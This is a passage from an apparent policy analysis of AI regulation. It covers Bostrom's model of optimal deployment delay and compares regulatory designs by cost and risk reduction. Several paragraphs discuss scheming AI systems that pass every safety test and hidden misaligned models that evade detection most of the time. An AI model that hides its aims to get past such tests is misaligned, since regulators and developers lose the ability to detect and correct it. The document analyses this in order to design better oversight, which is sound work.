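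In most versions of Bostrom's model, the best delay is a few years or less. Delays are shortest when safety work goes very fast or very slowly, because fast work soon removes the risk and waiting achieves little when work is slow. Caring less about the distant future lengthens the wait in the basic model. A large improvement in the quality of life shortens it, as does giving priority to the old and sick, who have less time left.

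He expects safety work to go fastest just after developers finish the system, when they can study it directly. Progress might be very rapid for weeks or months and fast for about another year, with diminishing returns after that. In many cases, the best plan is to develop the system quickly, then pause briefly before full deployment. This supports a capability trigger with a time limit, since the pause would begin when the capability appears and be brief.

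In another version, the developer doesn't know the initial risk, which could be anything from 1% to 99%, and runs tests as safety work proceeds. Each test fails with a probability equal to the true risk at that point. The best policy is to launch early if tests keep passing and wait if they keep failing. A fixed delay can't respond to test results, so this finding supports making some use of evidence when deciding when to launch. But the policy depends on riskier systems failing more often, so a developer who followed it would launch a scheming system that passed every test.

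Bostrom also lists ways a pause could do harm. Hardware and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advances in a sudden jump when the pause ends. An exemption for national security might move the work into the military, where there is less oversight. Enforcement could require a strong system of control, and a short pause could become a permanent ban.

The result depends heavily on whose interests count. Replying to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that a focus on existing people is the correct view, or the one he would endorse overall. If future generations also count, extinction is a far greater loss, and very long delays can be justified if they make it less likely, as Bostrom argued in 2003. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads *Optimal Timing* as an argument for accelerating AI development, a position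 he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

Bostrom's model also assumes an enormous benefit, a cure for ageing that gives people 1,400 years of life. An AI system that only writes better code will not do that, so delaying it would lose far fewer years of life. His argument for haste is therefore weakest for the systems that rules would cover today. It grows stronger as AI approaches the abilities he assumes, but the danger also grows.

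### Changing the rule to lower its cost

A government has options between a long hold on every capable model and no requirement until something goes wrong. It can change the rule to lower K, raise r or raise s. The table shows the loss at which each design becomes worthwhile, as a multiple of the full requirement's cost. It uses the earlier example with p at 5%, and the inputs are illustrative.

| Design | Assumed effect | Loss must exceed |
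|---|---|---|
| Full requirement for every capable model | Removes 50% of the risk | 88 × K |
| Simple safety case first | Costs a tenth as much and removes 20% of the risk | 22 × K |
| Harder safety case later | Costs the other nine-tenths and removes a further 30% | 131 × K |
| Requirement for risky uses only | Costs a quarter as much and keeps 80% of the benefit | 27 × K |
| Full requirement for one careful company only | Raises total risk by 25% | Never worthwhile |
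| Cheap monitoring and reporting for all, full requirement on evidence | Costs a twentieth as much and raises s from 55% to 77% | 11 × K |

#### A simple case first

Splitting the safety case into stages shows which parts are worthwhile. In the table, the simple case becomes worthwhile at a fairly low loss, and the harder case at a loss six times as large. A developer could complete the simple case for every capable model and move to the harder one only when the danger becomes more difficult to rule out.

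Anthropic has suggested a similar approach for automated research, in which earlier or more easily measured thresholds would trigger lighter versions of its recommended safeguards. It also suggests that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, so that developers need not write a new one for every release, and that regulators should try to spare smaller developers. Each of these changes lowers K without loosening the standard for the riskiest models.

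The weakness is the timing of the second stage. The regulator would again have to act on a forecast, because it would need to start that stage before the simple case stops being convincing and early enough for developers to prepare.

#### Only for risky uses

Acemoglu and Lensman give some theoretical support for limiting requirements to risky uses. In their model, a government can always improve on leaving firms alone by using a "regulatory sandbox", which keeps the new technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date. Without one, firms may adopt the technology first in the sectors where the public would suffer most, if the firms themselves would lose little, and a single tax can't always correct this.

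For misaligned AI, the first restricted use would probably be AI research. The rule would then cost much less, and fewer customers would switch to a rival. But it is much easier to move a general-purpose model to a new use than to move a factory to a new industry. The design removes most of the risk only if the developer can enforce the restriction, and the break-ins of 2026 are a reason not to assume it can.

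#### For every developer

Applying the requirement to the whole industry mainly changes r. In the two-company example, covering both companies turned a 25% increase in risk into a 50% reduction. The requirement then burdens more companies, but each gains less from a rival's delay.

Lifland and colleagues point out another benefit of their preferred rule, an independently assessed limit on risk. It would give companies a reason to agree to use AI algorithms that were safer but ten times less efficient, because the switch would lower each company's assessed risk. A company would be unlikely to accept this handicap alone. Lifland and colleagues also acknowledge that assessing risk is subjective, which makes this rule more vulnerable than simpler ones to an incompetent or malicious government.

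Lifland and colleagues would start with a temporary pause, which they think the American government could already impose with very little preparation, and work up to a limit on risk. This sequence imposes a large burden from the start, unlike Anthropic's lighter thresholds. Starting with a pause makes sense if AI will soon have catastrophic abilities, and they would consider skipping it otherwise.

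#### With a date for review

A fixed review date limits how long K can grow. It is most valuable for a standard that may prove impossible to meet, because it forces officials to decide again whether to continue. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains why they might not do so without a set date. Procedures can burden agencies so heavily that they become unable or unwilling to update their rules. Lawyers call this problem ossification, and it is especially serious when technology changes quickly.

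On the earlier figures, a review after six months would come slightly too late, since the hold stopped being worthwhile after 21 weeks. But if the rule ends automatically, a developer may wait for the date and do no safety work, which pushes r towards zero. Requiring progress reports, or letting officials renew the rule if they publish their reasons, would reduce that temptation. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit does not rely on a date alone, because the regulator revises the cap whenever it learns something important.

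#### Both triggers together

The design with the lowest cost in the table combines the triggers. Every capable model must meet low-cost requirements like those Casper and colleagues proposed, which raise s, while the long hold applies only after evidence of misalignment. A harmless model usually incurs only the cost of those requirements.

This works much less well against a schemer. In the earlier example, better detection and recognition raised the chance of catching a well-hidden model only from about 12% to 16%, so about 84% of such models would still go ahead. The combined design would then be worthwhile only for a loss of at least about 52 times K, rather than 11, while the full requirement would be worthwhile at about 41 times K. A regulator that worries mainly about scheming would have to add a measure that doesn't depend on catching the model, such as limits on the model's access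 to training code, or pay for research that makes hidden aims easier to find.
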